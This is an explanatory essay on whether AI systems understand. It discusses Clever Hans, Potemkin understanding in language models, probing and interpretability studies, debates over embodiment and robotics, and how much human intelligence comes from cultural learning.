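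The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied who questioned Hans, a horse who answered by tapping his hoof. Hans got 89% right when the questioner knew the answer and only about 6% when the questioner didn't. People tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he had learned to stop at that moment. His answers were evidence that he could read people's movements, not that he could do arithmetic, as his audience believed.

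Jones and Bergen's Turing test raises the same difficulty, because a machine can pass it by seeming human. Behaviour can still be good evidence, as Chen and colleagues hold, if testers vary the conditions. Pfungst found out what Hans was doing by changing the conditions until two explanations predicted different results.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models", a 2025 paper by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, applies this idea to exam questions. A few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of familiar ways. Someone who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, for example, can usually write a verse that follows it. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, we can learn much less about them from the same questions.

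Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. But after giving a correct definition, they failed roughly 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

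Some of these failures may have little to do with concepts. Models receive words as tokens rather than sounds, which makes rhyme unusually hard, but this doesn't explain the failures in game theory. People also recite definitions they can't apply, although a person who can see that two words don't rhyme would seldom offer them as a rhyme. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may fail less often. The result still shows that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model will use the concept correctly.

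### Looking for a board inside a network

Researchers can also look inside a model, which Pfungst couldn't do with Hans. They often use a probe, a small program for reading a fact from the model's internal activity. At each layer, that activity is a list of numbers, *h*. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above zero. If *h* is (0.5, 0.3) and the weights are 2 and −1, the total is 0.7, so the output is yes. Researchers choose the weights using examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones. If it does well on those, the information was somewhere in *h*.

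In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes on a network they called Othello-GPT. Othello is a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the discs they trap. The network was trained only on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5, F6", with no description of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. It almost never predicted an illegal one, which might mean that it tracked the board or that it had learned many patterns in which moves follow which.

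The simplest probes misclassified about a fifth of the squares, but probes that were themselves small neural networks misclassified fewer than 2%. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Simple probes trained to detect this distinction also worked almost perfectly.

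A probe can find information that the network never uses. The J-lens study discussed below makes this criticism of probes in general, and Li and colleagues had already addressed it with an experiment. They changed *h* so that the probe read one disc as flipped, and the network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could reach, so memorised games can't explain it. The network had built something like a board from text alone and was using it to choose moves.

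### Routes without a map, orbits without gravity

An internal board that is good enough for predicting moves may be no use for anything else. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi rides in New York. The best ones nearly always gave legal turns and found routes that reached the destination. Two rides that reach the same corner should have the same choices open to them, and the researchers used this principle to reconstruct the map that a network's predictions implied. It contained streets that don't exist, some passing over others. When the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two thirds. A network trained on random wanderings through the city handled detours much better, probably because its training data included what happens after an odd turn.

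In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test of whether a network can use its knowledge on a new task. They reason from the No Free Lunch theorem that the rules a learner favours when it has only a few examples show what it assumes about the world. For Othello, they give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled games, and have it label others. If two games reach the same board by different moves, a network that generalises from board positions should give them the same label. Across many random labellings, it should also often give different boards different labels. The second condition is needed because a network that labels everything 1 would meet the first perfectly.

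The networks did poorly. They tended to treat two boards alike when the same next moves were legal on both, even if the discs were in different places. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found, because Othello-GPT could represent the full board and use it to predict moves, but still rely on lists of legal moves when it had to learn something new.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted them accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then gave it a small amount of extra training on the gravitational force at points along an orbit. According to Newton, this force is proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance from the sun. The forces the network predicted were badly wrong, and the formulas that best described them looked nothing like Newton's and differed between samples of solar systems. Similarly,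 Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit before Newton explained the orbit by a force that also applies to other things.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier failure largely to the network's design. The earlier study divided each coordinate into 7,000 small intervals, each a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. It learned only a rough map of space, so it couldn't measure *r*, which it needed to compute 1/*r*². Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done.

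To get Newton's law, they had to limit how far back the network could look. For a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + *a*(Δ*t*)²

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions show how the planet is moving, so all that remains is to work out *a* from its distance to the sun. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can avoid this by fitting an ellipse and following it. When Liu and colleagues restricted the network to the recent past, its internal activity came to represent the force.

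Training a model on prediction can teach it a law of nature, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that it has learned one, because an ellipse predicts orbits just as well. Liu and colleagues also knew which answer they wanted. Someone studying an unfamiliar system wouldn't know how much of the past to hide from the network, and a model that learned the wrong shortcut might look perfect until somebody asked it a different question.

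### Changing a model's intermediate steps

These networks were each trained on one narrow subject, and a commercial language model might be different. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines several of Anthropic's Claude models. Its method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), measures how a small change in a model's internal activity would change the probability of each word in its present and later output, averaged over 1,000 texts. This links each word to a pattern of activity. The strongest patterns at any moment show which words the model is ready to use, whether or not it uses them.

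Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers detected it in the middle layers with the J-lens. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, this kind of swap produced the correct new answer 54% of the time in the smallest model and 70% in the two larger ones. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in that order before the answer, 49.

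This is what we would expect if the model identified the spider on the way to its answer. But the pattern for "spider" might already contain a trace of "8", and the swap might only have brought in a trace of "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the numbers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number.

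Other swaps show a limit of this kind of reasoning. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore used one representation of the language to answer questions and something else to write. A similar split might explain why a model can define a rhyme scheme but fail to follow it, though Gurnee and colleagues didn't test that.

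The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest word patterns at each position over a range of layers. The model could still classify sentences and pick answers out of a text, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero when they suppressed the patterns over the widest range of layers. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

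Gurnee and colleagues claim that the models have a small set of internal representations that many of their processes can read and use for flexible reasoning. They call this a global workspace, after a theory of how the brain shares information, but don't claim that it works just as the brain's does. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience, which is a separate question from whether they understand. They describe the J-lens, their method for finding these representations, as approximate. It finds only concepts with single-token names, and it shows which concepts are active but not how they fit together. Understanding a sentence requires knowing how its concepts fit together, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts but mean different things.

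Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, so outside checks are important. Anthropic invited several, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but urge caution in comparing the models with people, because the models lack a body and lasting memories of events.

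Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He considered another explanation for how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" The model might combine a vague "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without identifying France. He thinks this is unlikely, mainly because swapping the country in Claude works better at certain layers than swapping the capital. On some prompts in his replication, however, the two swaps worked about equally well. He thinks there is strong evidence that models store and use intermediate results, but he sees nothing special about the J-lens as a way of finding them.

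### What experiments can and can't decide

If understanding a subject means having a model of it that supports new inferences, experiments can show how much a system understands. Suppose engineers invent a machine that obeys unfamiliar rules and describe it to a language model. They could ask what would happen if one part were twice as heavy, and check whether the language model's internal activity tracks the relevant quantities. If they then changed its internal representation of one of those quantities, every answer that depends on that quantity should change to match. A system that passed these tests would understand that machine in Craik's sense, but it might still fail on a different machine. The orbit experiments are a reason to include questions unlike any in the training data.

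Experiments can also show whether a system applies a concept according to its own definition, and whether it can connect words with the things they name. A model with a camera might pick out a zebra in a field, which a text-only model can't do. But two researchers could agree on everything a text-only model does, and on everything that happens inside it, and still disagree about whether its word "zebra" refers to zebras, because one follows Putnam and the other follows Bender. In a survey of the debate, Millière and a colleague (2026) trace many disputes over language models to older philosophical disagreements of this kind about language and thought.

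No test of this sort could settle Searle's question. He stipulates that the man in the room gives perfect answers, and a longer rule book could include an internal board, a map or the law of gravity. If researchers found these things in a model, Searle would learn only what was in the book. Even if the model passed every future test, he would still deny that it understood anything, so test results don't count for or against his conclusion. The conclusion rests on his argument, which the systems reply gives some reason to doubt.

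## Whether intelligence needs a body

The robot reply to Searle was that a computer would understand its words if it had cameras and arms. People who agree that a body matters can mean different things. The weakest claim is that only physical work requires a body. A stronger claim is that a mind needs a body to acquire concepts, as a child perhaps has to lift things to learn what "heavy" means. The strongest is that a mind needs a body to have concepts at all, so that "heavy" would lose its meaning for someone who could no longer lift anything. Chen and colleagues' example of Stephen Hawking counts against the strongest claim but not the claim about acquiring concepts, because Hawking grew up with a healthy body.

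Brain researchers face a similar question. When people hear a word for seeing or moving, areas of the brain that handle vision or movement often become active. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* sets out three possibilities: this activity may be necessary for understanding the word, useful but not necessary, or neither.

### Skills that nobody can write down

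In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that skilled people follow rules they could write down. A learner driver may change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine and can't state a rule that covers every hill and load. Such a rule would need exceptions for ice and trailers, and then more rules for when the exceptions apply. Dreyfus argued that at some point a person simply sees what the situation calls for, whereas a program can only apply more rules.

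He thought much of this know-how comes from having a body. Chairs have no fixed shape, but we recognise them as things to sit on because we get tired and our bodies bend in certain places.

Dreyfus was largely right about expert systems, which broke down outside the situations their builders had foreseen. His original argument does not apply to neural networks, because nobody writes their rules. He accepted this in a later edition, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do without a similar body and needs, because these determine which things seem alike to us. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) provides evidence against this doubt, reporting that training on language prediction alone can give a model humanlike concepts of thousands of everyday objects. However, the model learned from text in which people with bodies had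 already grouped things in their own way.

### Starting with insects

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had similar doubts about rules. In papers such as "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), he argued that researchers should build simple but complete creatures that sense and act, then add abilities gradually. He inferred that perception and action were the hard part of intelligence, because evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move about and survive, but only a few million more to get from apes to human thought.

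Rodney Brooks's robots had no central model of the world. One layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors, and a higher layer could override a lower one. One of the robots, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

This approach produced useful machines, including robot vacuum cleaners, but none that could hold a conversation. Language models could pass law exams before any machine could reliably clear a table, so a system evidently can do some of what lawyers do without first mastering an insect's skills.

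This is Moravec's paradox again. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Like Brooks, he thought this was because the senses and movement had been evolving for much longer than abstract reasoning. LeCun made much the same point at Davos in January. Kahn quotes him as saying that language models succeeded "because language is easy", and that we still have no domestic robots.

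Moravec's paradox may also have a simpler explanation, which is that people have written down an enormous amount of reasoning but hardly anyone records what their fingers do when they fold a towel. If the missing recordings are the problem, robots should improve quickly once companies collect them, whereas if the tasks themselves are the problem, robots should improve slowly however much data they have.

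### Can thinking be separated from doing?

Some accounts of AGI, including the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out physical skill. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has long objected to separating intelligence from the body in this way. Her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four common fallacies about AI. It cites research suggesting that human thought is closely tied to perception, action and emotion.

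Repair work is hard to divide into physical and intellectual tasks. If a washing machine bangs when it spins, an engineer might rock the drum by hand, feel a little play in the bearing, and decide that the bearing is worn. Rocking the drum is a physical act, but it is also an experiment that she has to know to try. A system without a body can list the likely causes, but it must ask someone else to rock the drum, and an untrained person may not notice the play.

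The example shows that thinking often depends on information that only a body can collect, but the thinking itself could still happen elsewhere. To measure how much is lost when it does, testers could give beginners a camera and an earpiece, let a model direct some of them and an experienced engineer direct the rest, and compare the repairs. If the two groups did equally well, the model would lack only hands. If the engineer's group did much better, the model would also lack some of what she had learned by working with her hands.

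### A four-year-old's data

LeCun's best-known argument for learning from the physical world compares a child with a language model. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his estimate that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, has taken in about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes through both eyes. A large language model trains on roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

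His figures have changed a good deal. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put the flow of data from the eyes at 20 megabytes a second and the training text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model. By his newer figures, the two have about the same amount. The lower rate is better supported, since Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, a second.

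Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because data can take up many bytes and contain little information. An uncompressed video of a blank wall takes up as many bytes as one of a football match. According to *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), LeCun answers that video is more redundant than text, and that a system learning from unlabelled data needs redundancy. Some redundancy is necessary, because nothing can learn to predict random noise, and the regularities that make a video predictable include the facts that dropped things fall and hidden things stay where they were. But the video of the blank wall is more redundant than the one of the football match, and it teaches almost nothing. The data's value for learning depends on how much useful structure they contain, which a byte count doesn't measure for either the child or the model.

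*AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child hears at most about 105 million words by the age of four, assuming a generous 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. A model trained on 10¹³ tokens gets about 7.5 trillion words, some 70,000 times as many. So children must get a lot from sources other than words, whether their senses, acting on things, or what evolution gave them at birth.

Children born blind, however, miss all 10¹⁴ bytes of LeCun's visual data and still learn to talk and think. Thorbecke notes in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that people often cite Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that language is the best path to intelligent machines. But Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and she learned the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Her life shows how far a person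 can get with language and touch, but it is weak evidence about language alone.

### What people born blind know about colour

Colour is a good test of whether people need a sense to acquire the related concepts, since nobody can hear or touch it. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow without understanding what that meant.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but at only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Instead, they seem to have inferred appearance from the kind of animal,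 for example that a bat has a mammal's skin and a bird's shape.

Blind people can also reason about colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but explained why things have their colours in much the same way. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, quite a few blind participants thought polar bears were black, to absorb heat. The researchers also described objects from an imaginary island, such as a spiky green gem, and asked how likely another of the same kind was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same judgements, which they could not have remembered because the objects were invented.

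This is strong evidence that people can acquire a useful concept of colour without seeing it, though the concept still lacks something. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Everyone in these studies also had a body, with touch, hearing and years of handling things. The studies show that one sense is dispensable, but a language model would have to do without much more.

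In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. All three gave more colours to a fairy tale book, which has to attract children, than to an instruction manual. The average correlation between estimates was 0.72 among sighted people, 0.59 between blind and sighted people, and about 0.50 between GPT-4 and either group. GPT-4 explained its answer for the manual with "Most I've seen", so its explanations are a poor guide to how it reached its estimates.

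### What models recover from text

Colour is only one feature of a concept. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined 18 features of about 4,400 words. Four models rated, for example, how pleasant a flower is, how much we experience it by smell, and how much we experience it through hand actions. The researchers then compared the models' ratings with people's ratings. The table shows how often they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

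| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as pleasantness or size | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory, such as smell or touch | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor, such as use of the hand or foot | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

This is the pattern we'd expect if text contains less information about the body than about everything else. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4, which they believe was trained on images, improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on features closely related to vision. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and Google's Gemini, which was also trained on images, did not reach the human standard on any of the sensory features. Researchers also disagree about what GPT-4 was trained on, and Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text.

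A low score may also mean that a model has the information but doesn't use the rating scale as people do. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave a later model, GPT-4o-mini, extra training on human ratings. The correlation between its overall arrangement of other words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation to 0.58 on English words, so the model hadn't just memorised numbers for particular words.

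The model gained no new senses from this training, so the gap doesn't show that a machine needs a body to give humanlike ratings. But the human ratings are reports from people with bodies. The improvement also depended on the form of the training. When Wu and colleagues trained the model with questions and answers about sensory features, it hardly improved at rating them. A person who knows what shouting involves can usually use that knowledge both to answer questions and to give ratings.

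Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that nobody knows how much sensory experience language already contains. If people's descriptions of smells preserve most of what matters about smells, a text-only model has had indirect access to that information.

### How robots use language models

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models. Such a model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs a short series of motor movements. The robot carries out some of them, takes new pictures, and repeats the cycle many times before the cup reaches the sink. Developers usually train the model on recordings of people steering robots through tasks.

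The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a recent example, π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence. It combines an open Google language model of four billion weights with a network of 860 million weights that produces the movements. Another network generates pictures of how the scene should look after the next step. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 matched its earlier specialised models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also folded T-shirts 80% of the time on a type of robot arm for which the company had collected no folding data. This suggests that such a model needn't learn everything separately for each body.

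It is harder to establish whether these systems can do new tasks. Physical Intelligence's main example was putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot failed on its own and succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. The company searched its data and found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public collection. In one of the public recordings, a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which The Decoder judged very close to the supposedly new task.

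### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The most ambitious test so far comes from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Its founder, Brett Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes around San Francisco and put its robots to work there without training them in those homes. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. They ran a network called Helix 2.5 and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. An otherwise comparable model that hadn't first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour did so in 9%.

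These are the company's own figures, and no outside researchers have reviewed them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that the robots had trained on the same three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes were new to them. If results on the three tasks were independent, a robot would complete all three about 18% of the time. A rival, 1X, is selling a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote human expert for complicated tasks.

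Other results also tend to be worse in less familiar situations. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports on short tasks of a kind the robot had trained on. *HEIR* (2026) found that openly available models often failed badly in household scenes until researchers trained them further for those scenes, and *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested tasks missing from the training data. The tests in the table differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

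| Model | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| VLAct | Short, familiar tasks with one arm | 92.5% |
| Lingbot-VLA2 | Moving objects in household scenes, after further training | 68% |
| Helix 2.5 | Whole chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| π0.5 | Tasks missing from the training data | 24% |

Figure's jump from 9% to 56% supports the view that robots have lagged behind chatbots partly for lack of recordings. The company evidently agrees, since it plans to spend a billion dollars within a year paying people to film themselves doing chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*).

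But recordings may not be the only problem. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movement, over six times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. The model set a record on RoboCasa365, a test of household tasks in simulated kitchens, with a success rate of 57.4%. A child uses all her senses and chooses what to try, so an hour of childhood is not equivalent to an hour of robot data. Still, the comparison suggests that children learn from experience much more efficiently than these models do, a difference that the amount of data alone cannot easily explain.

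### Predicting the world from video

LeCun thinks the method is at fault. In remarks published by Brown University (2026), he says a system can use a world model to plan. A robot with such a model could try out actions in it before moving.

Learning one from video is difficult because so much in a video is unpredictable. Suppose a ball on top of a ridge will roll left or right with equal probability, and a network must predict the brightness of a spot on the left, which will be 1 if the ball arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If the network predicts *g*, its average squared error is

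½(1 − *g*)² + ½*g*²

which is smallest when *g* is 0.5. The best prediction of this kind is therefore half a ball on each side, and across a whole picture the result is a blur.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns each part of a video into a list of numbers, and another predicts the list for a missing part from the list for the visible part. The lists can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the path of every droplet in a splash. Developers also have to prevent the first network from giving every scene the same list, because the predictions would then be perfect but contain no information about the video.

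Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. To plan, it predicted the results of several actions and chose the one whose result was closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories it hadn't trained in, it moved cups and boxes successfully in 65% to 80% of trials. That is a good result for so little robot data, but moving a cup is much simpler than making a bed, and somebody had to supply the picture of the goal.

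LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to develop world models, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He says the company's video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen, and he expects the first uses to be in factories and engines. Detecting impossible events falls far short of what a robot needs to act in the physical world, so his claim doesn't yet show that this approach is better for robots. The two approaches are also beginning to merge, since π0.7 combines a language model with a small world model that generates an image of the next step.

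### What would show that a body is dispensable

Researchers could test whether a machine needs a body to acquire concepts by training two models on the same text and also giving one of them data from sensors and movement. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the concepts of grounded and ungrounded models don't differ measurably, there is little reason to say that grounding matters. The test would need questions that nobody had answered in writing, such as whether a newly designed handle would slip in a wet hand. If the text-only model did as well as the other on questions about touch and movement, in several formats and without training on human ratings, a machine would not need its own body to acquire these concepts, though it would still depend on the people with bodies who wrote the text. If the text-only model's errors stayed concentrated in these questions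 however much text it was trained on, LeCun would have good evidence for his view.

The claim that a machine needs a body to have any concepts is harder to test. If engineers disconnected the cameras and arms from a trained model, its weights would stay the same, and so would its answers to written questions. Anyone who claimed that the model had lost its concepts would have to say, as Searle does of the Chinese room, that no answer could show it still had them.

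## How much of human intelligence is culture

A language model depends on what people have written, but people also depend on what others know. Many anthropologists and psychologists think humans outdo other apes mainly because they learn so much from one another. If they are right, comparing a machine with a single human brain leaves out much of what makes people capable.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, a device that turns one way and can't slip back. Somebody improves a tool, others copy it closely enough to keep the improvement, and the next inventor starts from there. Chimpanzees learn from one another too. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia failed for three months to open a puzzle box, but 14 of them learned how after the researchers trained demonstrators. Still, chimpanzee technology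 seems to change very little. Archaeologists in Ivory Coast have dug up stones that chimpanzees used to crack nuts about 4,300 years ago, and chimpanzees there still crack nuts with stones.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for the role of culture in human intelligence using the example of explorers who ran out of supplies. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers later made their own. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the traditional way of preparing it removes most of the danger. The explorers skipped some steps, and both men died, probably in part from lack of the vitamin. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

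Henrich chose expeditions that failed, and a few months is little time to learn to live in a desert. But the danger of nardoo is hard to discover alone, because the plant fills the stomach and harms people slowly. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha but lacked a recipe that had taken generations to develop.

### Comparing children with apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They were testing two explanations of human intelligence. If human brains are better at everything, young children should beat apes at problems of every kind, but if humans are specialised for learning from others, children should be ahead mainly in dealing with people.

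Every participant did the same 16 tasks. In one physical task, they had to keep track of a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, and in another they had to reach a reward with a stick. In the social learning task, they watched someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

| Kind of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
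|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Following gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. However, both results depend heavily on a few trials. Without the three trials of learning by watching, the children's social lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. The tie on causes and tools depends on a single trial with a stick, in which 74% of chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of children. On the other three tasks of that kind, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues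 acknowledge that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes generally, including other people's intentions.

The difference in age also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and their brains still had years of growing to do. Human adults far outperform chimpanzees on physical problems, but the children's tie with the chimpanzees can't show whether that is because of culture or because adults' brains have finished developing.

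The study also doesn't show that evolution alone produced the children's social lead. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's view that many strategies for learning from others are themselves learned in childhood, and the children had already had two and a half years of practice. But the apes had grown up in close contact with human carers and still learned almost nothing by watching, so some difference between human and ape brains must be involved. The study is good evidence that humans have an early advantage in learning from others, and weaker evidence that their brains have no other advantage.

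### How a population can lose a skill

A population can become less skilled without anybody becoming less intelligent. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) offers this as an explanation for the loss of technology in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, although stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

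Henrich's model has *N* people who share a skill, such as making nets, each with a numerical skill level. In every generation, the learners try to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Henrich describes their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak is a distance *a* below the best net-maker's skill, so *a* measures how much skill people usually lose in copying. Its width, *b*, measures how much the learners differ.

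Two properties of this curve give the result. The best of *N* people is on average *b* × ln *N* above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average of the curve is also 0.577*b* above its peak. So the expert starts *b* × ln *N* above the present average, and the learners' average comes out at the expert's skill minus *a* plus 0.577*b*. Adding these steps together gives

change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

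If *b* is 1 and *a* is 6, a group of 100 loses about 0.8 per generation and a group of 1,000 gains about 1.5. A group of about 227 breaks even. For a more complex skill, which is harder to copy, *a* might be 8.

| People who share the skill | Simpler skill (*a* = 6) | More complex skill (*a* = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| 1,000 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4,000 | +2.9 | +0.9 |

A population that shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 therefore keeps improving the simpler skill while it gradually loses the complex one. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved as bone tools disappeared. Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians were effectively learning from one another when Europeans arrived. Small groups are also more likely to lose a skill by chance, for instance if the only two canoe builders die young. *Model 9*, a tutorial based on Henrich's model, also covers this risk.

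### Testing the effect of group size

Experiments mostly support the model. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they designed arrowheads, a simple task, and fishing nets, a harder one. Larger groups forgot less of what they had seen at the start and improved on it more often. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues ran chains of ten laboratory "generations". Learners who saw the work of five people from the previous generation got steadily better at editing an image, while those who saw only one person's work didn't improve. When the chains began with trained knot-tyers, skill declined more slowly with five teachers than with one. But in 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had found no benefit from larger groups when people made paper aeroplanes. Henrich allows that people can improve very simple things by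 experimenting alone.

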